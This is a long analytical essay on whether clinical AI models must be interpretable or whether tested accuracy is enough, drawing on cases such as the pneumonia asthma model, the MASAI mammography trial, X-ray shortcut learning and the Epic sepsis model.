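A designer can change one graph in an additive model without altering the others. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not change the baseline. In the illustrative example, deleting the asthma graph would raise the predicted risk for an otherwise average patient with asthma from 5.4% to about 10.7%.

The designer could also redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk above average. This would remove the false reassurance, but the designer would need medical judgement to decide how far to raise the risk, because the records include no patients treated at home.

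Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a program, GAM Changer, for making such edits and used it with a physician on the pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which they considered conservative because asthma might actually increase risk. They also edited the graph for age, where predicted risk fell so sharply after 100 that these patients scored about the same as people 30 years younger. The physicians feared that very old people would lose care they needed, so the team kept predicted risk flat after 100. This change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in their sample, and the edited model wrongly predicted death for two more survivors.

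Such edits can lower a model's accuracy on the old records even when they make it safer, because the deleted pattern did predict who survived. Accuracy on those records is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit is right. One of seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model worried that people could add any relationship they liked. The tool lets users undo edits and record their reasons, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful changes are still possible.

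If designers deleted the asthma column and retrained the model, it could still partly recover the pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which the records also list. In his slides, Caruana advises designers to keep suspect features in the data, let the model learn whatever it can from them, and then edit the result. He says in the 2017 talk that removing the variables does not solve the problem, which casts doubt on one of the repairs the team had considered for the neural network.

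### Testing an opaque model for the same pattern

Designers who had only the neural network could still have looked for the asthma pattern. For each of the 4,352 test patients, they could have compared the predicted risk with the asthma entry set to "no" and then to "yes", and averaged the differences. If switching the entry to "yes" had typically lowered the predicted risk from about 11% to about 5%, the problem would have been obvious without anyone interpreting the network's 600 or so weights.

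If the designers switched asthma on in a patient's record, they would also have to raise the patient's number of diseases by one, because that number is one of the 46 features and includes asthma. Otherwise the record would describe an impossible patient, and the network's output might be misleading.

More importantly, somebody has to think of testing asthma. In the 1990s the team got that idea from the readable rule. They could also have tested each of the 46 features in turn and shown a doctor the results, without suspecting asthma in particular. This would probably have exposed the patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease as well, if the network had learned them.

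Combinations of features are harder to check than single features. There are 1,035 pairs and 15,180 sets of three, and many features have a range of values. A network might rate asthma correctly in most people but treat it as protective in young patients with a normal temperature. GA2M cannot contain an effect that depends on three features at once, because its formula has no three-feature terms. The team could not rule out such effects in the neural network, so their fear of other hidden problems was reasonable, even though they could have checked each feature separately.

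### A correct prediction for the wrong decision

London argues that medicine should put tested accuracy ahead of explanation, and does not accept that the asthma prediction was biased in itself. If the purpose is to predict who will die under standard care, the model correctly rates patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals could use it to find groups who need more care than they now receive. But it is unsuitable for deciding whom to send home, because that decision depends on the risk before treatment. London adds that this problem applies to all the patients in the data, since treatment affected everyone's outcome to some degree.

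London concludes that designers should work out which decisions their data can support, test the model for those decisions, and restrict it to them. On this view, readability also creates a danger, because people may mistake the model's associations for causes.

Caruana partly agrees with this. In the 2017 talk, Caruana explains that an insurer setting prices would want the model to count asthma as lowering the risk of death, and labels the unedited model "Correct for Actuarial Use" on a later slide. But Caruana concludes that, because the same model can be right for one use and wrong for another, people need to see what it has learned before they can judge whether it suits theirs.

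London is right that the general problem was visible without reading any model. Cooper and colleagues knew that hospital records could not show how patients would do at home, and they stated their assumption. The asthma rule identified a group of patients for whom that assumption was probably false. Without the rule, the designers would have known that the model might be unsafe for some patients but not which ones.

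A trial before general use, which London also recommends, might have missed the problem. Cooper and colleagues had proposed one in which randomly chosen doctors would use the model and the others would not. Suppose each group treated 1,000 patients, about 77 of them with asthma. If the model's users sent all 77 home, the illustrative death rates imply about seven extra deaths. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 14 deaths between groups of that size.

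The doctors in such a trial might also have ignored the model's advice about asthma because they knew the condition was dangerous. That would have protected their patients but made the fault harder to detect. A pattern involving a less familiar condition would have been more dangerous, since doctors would have had less reason to overrule the model.

### How much of the problem was opacity?

The rule-writing program, logistic regression and GA2M are all readable, and all three learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The fault came from using records of treated patients to decide who could go without treatment. Readability only gave the team a better chance of finding the fault. The case is good evidence for that advantage, because a standard accuracy test would have given the models higher scores for learning the pattern.

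The case is weaker evidence that designers of opaque models cannot find or repair the models' faults. The team withheld the network before it could affect any patient, and Caruana and colleagues do not report any attempt to examine it by changing its inputs. They also believed they could repair the asthma problem once they knew about it. They had difficulty with problems they had not thought of, and the later discoveries about chest pain and lung disease suggest that such problems existed.

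Those discoveries are also a reason not to rely too much on readable models. The 1990s team had such models and still missed both patterns. According to Caruana, the rule-writing program had not learned any rules about chest pain or heart disease. The rule sets that Cooper and colleagues used in the 1997 comparison were also long, with between 90 and 427 rules each, so a strange rule would have been easy to overlook. The readmission model that Caruana and colleagues built later has more than 4,000 terms. They said experts could not feasibly examine all of them, and demonstrated the model by showing the six most important terms for each of three patients.

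Designers can use a readable model to help check an opaque one. They can fit the readable model to the same data, ask doctors which of its patterns look wrong, and then test the opaque model for each of those patterns. This works when the columns in the data have medical meanings, as they did in the pneumonia records. With an X-ray, designers must first work out which features of the image the model is using.

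## Is proof that a system works enough, as it is for many drugs?

Designers can count how often a model reads X-rays correctly even when they cannot tell which features of the image it relies on. London argues that in medicine such counts usually deserve more trust than explanations, because medical theory is so often wrong.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its action remains uncertain. Other treatments had a convincing rationale but harmed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. Researchers who gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer stopped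 their trial early because more of these people developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there, though researchers had some theory to support most of them.

London concludes that the results of rigorous trials are often more reliable than the theories that explain them. Opacity does not set AI apart from the rest of medicine, because doctors' judgement can be opaque too. When a patient differs from the people in a trial, the doctor adjusts the treatment based on experience, and a colleague may not be able to tell what information the doctor used.

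The last step of the argument is that preferring a less accurate model can harm patients. If an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 85, a hospital that insists on the readable model misses five more cancers and needs some other benefit to make up for them. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, London writes that without assurance of such a benefit, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". London's argument gives no reason to choose the opaque model if both find the same number of cancers.

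### The tests London asks for

London does not propose that hospitals simply trust accurate software. In place of explanations, London asks for several safeguards:

- Regulators should limit each system to the specific tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.
- Designers should make sure that their data and methods suit the decision the system will support.
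- During development, designers should test the system on several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and look for the conditions in which it stops working.
- Before clinical use, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, using outcomes that matter to patients.
- After release, someone should keep auditing the system and reassess its accuracy as clinical practice changes.

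Some of these tasks require understanding, though not always of the model. To judge whether data suit a decision, designers need to know how hospitals treated the patients in the records, as the asthma dispute showed. To find the conditions in which a system stops working, designers can vary the scanner, the lighting or the patients' ages, but they can't test every condition, and knowing what the model relies on would help them choose which to test.

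### Relying on a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why testing can justify trust, called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. On this theory, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can retrace the calculation.

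Evidence of reliability comes from four sources. Developers can compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects the model's core features or is an accident of how they built it. They can also look at how earlier systems performed in use and ask experts to judge the results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools only move the problem of opacity to a second program. If that program draws a heat map to explain the first, people need a reason to believe that the map represents the first program correctly, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it has less force against interpretable models, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about whether their account requires transparency. They write that it does not, but later call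 transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers the theory promising but too vague to guide anyone, because it sets no validation procedures and no minimum accuracy. Its formal definition compares two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that was right by luck)

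If a system only has to outperform the alternative to count as reliable, it can qualify because the alternative is very poor. For example, a dosing program that is right 55% of the time would count as reliable if the old one was right half the time, although no hospital should use it.

Even a reliable output does not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups could say they were putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this difference between being justified in believing an output and being justified in acting on it. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear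 black-box algorithms.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

In a randomised drug trial, researchers assign patients at random to receive the drug or not, so the two groups should be alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else that could affect the outcome, including factors nobody has thought of. If the treated group does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause. Researchers can establish this without knowing how the drug works. Similarly, they can use a trial of an AI system to test whether patients do better when their doctors use it, even if nobody can explain how it works.

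The comparison with drugs is weaker outside the trial. Grote argues that results from drug trials often carry over to ordinary clinics if the relevant groups of patients took part, although philosophers dispute how far. An AI system may perform much worse in another hospital in the same city, because scans vary with the machine, its settings and the person operating it, while a tablet's ingredients stay the same. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

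Grote's main example is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which Beede and colleagues (2020) studied in Thailand. The system had surpassed eye specialists during development, but poor lighting in a Thai hospital produced many photographs that it could not grade. The case is good evidence that accuracy in development does not guarantee useful results in a clinic. It is weaker evidence against opacity, because staff could see that the system was failing to grade photographs, and people could find the lighting problem without understanding the network.

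Software also changes after its trial. Once designers retrain a model, the old trial is evidence about a slightly different product. Unlike drug companies, though, designers can run the new version on every stored case from the old trial and list the patients for whom the model's answer changed. This would not show how doctors respond to the new answers, but it would catch many accidental changes quickly and cheaply.

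Knowing how a drug works can help researchers predict its side effects, though not dependably. Aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation but also protect the stomach lining. This explains why aspirin can cause stomach bleeding, and knowing it helped chemists design painkillers that were gentler on the stomach. One of them, rofecoxib, raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, which researchers could not establish from the mechanism alone. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed the danger.

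A designer can use knowledge of a model in the same way. If the designer knows that a model relies on a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays, they can predict trouble at any hospital that doesn't print the label, before a patient there is harmed. London's argument allows for this, since London objects to making explanation a general requirement but doesn't deny that it can be useful. Explanation can also support testing, because designers can use it to decide what to test next.

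Ignorance about lithium also differs from ignorance about a model because it concerns the human brain, which nobody designed. People made the model, and its designers can read and change every number in it. Grote cites critics who argue that technical systems malfunction because of people's design choices, so people must be able to examine the technical details.

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, disputes the lithium comparison because of what the doctor knows in each case. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows the main facts behind the decision, such as the patient's unstable mood and how similar patients fared in trials. A doctor given an opaque recommendation would not know whether the patient's age, sex or medical history had much influence on it. Chan would allow opaque systems only when doctors can confirm the answer independently, or when patients are so ill that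 they have little to lose.

Chan's objection is strongest when a system recommends a treatment that nobody has tested for the patient's illness, because the doctor has no trial to look up. A system that reads scans for one disease is more like lithium than Chan allows. Its users cannot tell which parts of the scan mattered, but they can find out what kinds of patients were in the trial and how often the system was right.

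### Accuracy and benefit to patients

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that a more accurate system does not necessarily improve patients' health. People have to act on a system's output, and they may do so less often if they do not understand it. In the earlier example, suppose doctors follow 70% of the opaque model's correct alerts and 90% of the readable model's. Patients would then benefit from 63 of the opaque model's 90 detections and about 76 of the readable model's 85, so the less accurate model would help more people.

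These percentages are invented, but Hatherley and colleagues cite research on "algorithmic aversion", in which people keep rejecting a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find the program opaque. In one set of interviews, some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas, and one said it "doesn't have to be very accurate". However, Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

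The objection only partly answers London. A trial of the kind London wants would count the patients who benefited, and so would show that the opaque model had helped only 63. The objection is stronger against designers who measure only accuracy on stored cases. Hatherley and colleagues do not reject opaque systems altogether, and they accept that such systems could bring large benefits. They oppose a blanket preference for accuracy, just as London opposes one for simplicity.

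Other philosophers accept testing for some decisions and want explanations for others. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, allows that validation may sometimes be enough for a doctor to rely on an output. But if an opaque system ranked removing both breasts as a patient's best option, the patient and doctor could not discuss the choice properly without knowing why. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, value transparency because doctors can learn from the reasons for a model's output. For example, a doctor might discover that the output was based partly on a genetic risk the doctor had overlooked.

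Neither argument shows that designers need explanations to find faults. Lim and colleagues grant that designers can establish a model's reliability and fairness by comparing enough of its outputs with existing data. This is true for any group of patients that designers think to check, but less clearly so for groups that nobody has defined.

### Do readable models cost accuracy?

London's charge of lethal prejudice does not apply where interpretable models perform as well as opaque ones, which Rudin thinks is often the case with structured clinical data. Rudin adds that understanding the results can matter more than a small gain in performance, because it lets designers prepare the data better and refit the model. As Hatherley and colleagues report this view, designers should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions only after showing that no interpretable model is as accurate.

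The comparison by Caruana and colleagues supports Rudin's position for tables of patient data, since their readable model predicted pneumonia deaths and readmissions about as well as the opaque models did. But the comparison dates from 2015 and covers only those two tasks, so it does not show that a readable model will always do as well.

Grote doubts that the simplest models, such as regression formulas and decision trees, can replace neural networks for images, but is more hopeful about hybrids, in which designers build readable parts into a network. One example is the BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019. It assesses small patches of an image separately and adds up the evidence, so a person can see how much each patch contributed. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it performed almost as well as the leading networks of the time. A designer could use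 it to see that a label in the corner of an X-ray was influencing the answer, but might still not know what the network had detected in a patch of lung.

In 2021 Barnett and colleagues built a hybrid for mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening. Radiologists marked the edges of breast masses in some of the training images. The network learned typical examples of these edges and compared new images with them, and the training penalised it for using irrelevant parts of the image. It distinguished malignant from benign masses with an AUC of about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. Grote points out that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have done on the same task, so we cannot tell from this result how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making the network interpretable.

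A small lead in a published comparison may also disappear in practice. Grote cites a 2022 review in which Varoquaux and Cheplygina found that the scores of the top medical imaging models on one benchmark were noisy when researchers evaluated them on another. Grote would accept somewhat lower accuracy for a model that people understand fairly well and that performs consistently across hospitals. That is reasonable if the model is more stable, but designers would have to test it in several hospitals to find out.

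### A randomised trial in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial is an example of London's approach in practice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in a paper titled *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI support.

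In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each one from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also highlighted suspicious findings. Its developers had used more than 200,000 scans to train and test it, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

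The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial tested whether AI support was no more than 20% worse than standard screening by this measure.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
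| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its aim, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AusDoc's headline, which announces a 12% cut, is therefore too strong.

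The gains are clearer in breast screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and screening detected 29% more cancers. Sensitivity rose across age groups and levels of breast density, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

The rise in sensitivity doesn't show how much the extra detections helped women. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, while about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared later. Screening with AI support therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later, and that difference could be due to chance. Some of the other extra detections may have been slow-growing cancers that a later screening would have caught in time, or cancers that would never have caused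 harm. Longer follow-up could help show how many women benefited.

The researchers obtained this evidence without explaining any of the system's scores, so the trial supports London's claim that testing can justify using an opaque system in medicine. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram and could catch what the system missed, so the trial does not show how the system would perform alone.

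The trial was also far too small to reveal rare faults. Suppose the system failed on a type of breast tissue that one woman in 1,000 has. About 53 women in the AI group would have had it, and at the trial's overall cancer rate, we would expect fewer than one of them to have cancer. The system could therefore have missed every such cancer without visibly affecting the results.

### What refusing opaque systems might cost

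Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) argue in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* that interpretable models may be impossible with generative AI and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. If so, a hospital that refused opaque systems would have to do without these tools.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) suggests what patients might lose. Its system, MAI-DxO, imitates a panel of clinical experts who reach a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. It diagnosed 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The difficult set contained 304 cases, and doctors without references solved 22% of them, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO'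 공개* (박, 2026), a report from the Korean news site iNews24.

If these results carried over to hospitals, doctors who refused the system would miss the correct diagnosis in 47 more of every 100 very difficult cases. But the cases were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish what would happen to patients. The comparison also favors the system because, as 박's report mentions, specialists or teams normally handle such cases, while the doctors tested were internists and general practitioners. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could supply some of the evidence London asks for.

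These figures are still large enough to matter. The readable models for hospital records were almost as accurate as the opaque ones, so requiring them would have done patients little harm. With a general diagnostic system, the alternative may be a doctor working alone, and even a fraction of the measured gap would mean many missed diagnoses.

### What regulators require

Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union put more weight on performance than on explanation. Allen and colleagues summarise the rules as they stood in 2025. The FDA classifies medical software by intended use and risk, and makers of high-risk systems must show that the systems are safe and effective before selling them. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency applies its medical device regulations to AI and has published principles on transparency and on "predetermined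 change control", in which a maker sets out in advance how it will update a system.

EU law comes closest to requiring explanations. Medical AI must comply with the EU's device regulations, and the AI Act adds requirements for transparency and human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations begin in stages. Its transparency rules require makers to design high-risk systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. These rules are meant to help users and don't require the whole model to be readable, so a maker could comply without understanding every fault.

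Regulators do not always require the trials that London wants. In the United States, many devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, where the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a randomised trial. A company can therefore sell an opaque system without explaining how it works or showing in a trial that it improves patients' health.

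Allen and colleagues propose matching the evidence required to the risk. Hospitals would ask whether there is good scientific reason to expect the system to work, what could go wrong when staff introduce it, and whether the likely benefits justify the harms. They would treat a high-risk system as experimental, with research ethics approval, close human oversight and rigorous clinical evidence, while a minimal-risk system would need only light supervision and monitoring. The scheme does not require anyone to understand the model, but hospitals must judge what could go wrong before deciding how much evidence to demand. If nobody has foreseen a serious fault, they may put the system in the wrong category and ask for too little evidence.

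## How were known failures of clinical AI found?

Past failures provide evidence on both the warning from Cabitza and colleagues and London's case for testing. Researchers have described several in enough detail to show what first made someone suspicious, whether anyone looked inside the model, and whether the model had already been used on patients.

### Scores that dropped in another hospital

When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) wrote *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they knew of no study that had tested whether X-ray networks work in hospitals that supplied none of their training data. They had reason to doubt that the networks would, because other researchers had found signs that networks for classifying everyday photographs score lower on new pictures than in published tests.

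Researchers rebuilt CheXNet, a published network for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. They trained one version on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, one on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and one on both. A patient care network in Indiana supplied images for testing only. The three sources supplied 158,323 X-rays in total.

| Trained on | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
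|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Models trained on X-rays from a single source scored lower in Indiana than on X-rays from that source. Chance could explain this difference, but not the other three drops in score. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

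The score of 0.931 was misleading even for the two hospitals that produced it. The joint model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. If we pair each patient who has pneumonia with each patient who does not, about 73% of the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a formula that ignored the image and used only the hospital's average pneumonia rate. It reached an AUC of 0.861.

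They then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals, using groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. When both halves had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the shortcut raised its score at those two hospitals to 0.899 and lowered its score in Indiana to 0.641.

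Zech and colleagues ran these tests before they looked at what in an image identified its hospital. A separate network identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heat maps, a type of saliency map, highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But hiding the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

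The network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error. The researchers found out why by looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. No patients were at risk, because the screening task was a simulation.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) began with a more specific suspicion about how the training data had been assembled. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce early in the pandemic, so many teams took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering, then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Anyone could have spotted this problem by reading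 the description of the data, without examining a model.

DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that the teams behind these models had mostly published instructions for building them rather than the models themselves. DeGrave and colleagues therefore built their own versions, eventually hundreds of them. The main training set combined 408 COVID-positive X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region.

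DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible causes of the drop in performance. Simpler models showed as large a drop. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the image. Training on the Spanish images instead did not prevent it, even though the positive and negative cases in that set came from the same region.

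The explanation tools came next. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. A second tool, a generative adversarial network (GAN), redrew negative X-rays to resemble positive ones. It altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and borders.

The researchers checked these clues by editing images by hand. In one test, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

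The explanation tools also exposed a weakness in external validation, which means testing on patients from places that supplied no training data. The maps suggested that the networks were using the position of the patient's shoulders, which differed between positive and negative images in both the original and the Spanish data. A network could therefore use the same shortcut in the new hospitals, so part of its score on the external test probably didn't reflect an ability to detect disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease, a lower estimate than an external test alone would have given them.

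The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it in patient care or only for research.

A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, searched the datasets themselves. The researchers trained networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If one of these networks can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can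 rule out only the shortcuts that someone has trained a network to detect.

### Ink, rulers and chest drains

Some shortcuts come from the care a patient has already received. For example, surgeons mark suspicious moles with violet ink, which may still show in later photographs. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a skin cancer network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink, then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

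| Pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 harmless moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

Because the moles were the same each time, the researchers could attribute the extra false alarms to the ink without knowing how the network worked. Heat maps supported the result by linking the false alarms to the blue markings. Winkler and colleagues suggest that melanomas in the training images carried ink more often than harmless moles did, but their experiment did not test this. With ink, the network raised false alarms for more than half of the harmless moles, yet the AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 because ink raised the scores of harmless and malignant moles alike. AUC alone would not have shown how common the false alarms had become.

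The same group later tested the effect of scale bars, the small rulers that appear in many pictures of skin. Four kinds of scale bar reduced the network's specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, according to a summary in Physician's Weekly. At 0%, the network classified every harmless mole as a melanoma. The errors in both studies were more likely to lead to unnecessary treatment than to missed cancer. The network was on the market, so the problem may have affected patients, but neither study measured harm.

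Chest drains produced the more dangerous error. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which can be fatal if untreated. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a tube that drains air from the chest, so by the time a drain appears on an X-ray, a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues had mentioned in 2018 that a network might learn to spot the obvious tube instead of the subtle collapse.

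*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect in a copy of CheXNet that Zech had published. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the cases of collapsed lung (pneumothorax) it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall figure looked good even though the model did worst on the patients who most needed it.

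This discovery required someone who knew what a drain was and why it mattered, but it did not require a second hospital or an explanation tool. Testing at a second hospital might not have helped. Zech and colleagues point out that shortcuts based on common medical practice may carry over well to other hospitals, because doctors there insert drains too.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to replace the radiologist with a program. It grouped the test images by the network's internal description of each one and compared the groups' error rates. Among the pneumothorax images, 17% of the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error group, so the grouping roughly reproduced the known problem. On a collection of bone X-rays, the program failed to separate the types of case that the researchers already knew to be harder. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used a similar automatic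 search to study differences in model performance between male and female patients. It found that a model's confidence in a pneumothorax was higher whenever a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

The paper by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues includes a rarer case, in which designers reported a weakness in their own model. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro had helped build a network for detecting hip fractures, with an almost perfect AUC of 0.994. After they labelled the test images by fracture type, they found that it caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. A radiologist's list of fracture types was enough to reveal this, but the method would have missed poor performance on any type not on the list.

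### A sepsis alarm already in use

The Epic Sepsis Model is the clearest case of patients being exposed to a clinical AI failure. The model recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic Systems' software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model after Epic released it in 2018. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan checked it without a particular fault in mind, because it was widely used and had received little independent evaluation.

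*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alarm threshold used in the study, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alarm is supposed to help.

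Singh traced the discrepancy to how Epic defined sepsis during development, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The researchers could identify this badly chosen training target from a description of how Epic built the model.

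Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh did not say Epic's analysis was mistaken, and attributed the difference to the two definitions of sepsis. Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

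The first Epic model was opaque to hospitals because the company kept its details private. Wong and his co-authors complained of "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents", in a passage that McKnight's Senior Living quotes. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the model as a regression formula with fixed weights, so Epic's own designers could have read every weight. The case is therefore poor evidence that complexity hides faults from designers, though it suggests that they can release a flawed model even when they can read its formula.

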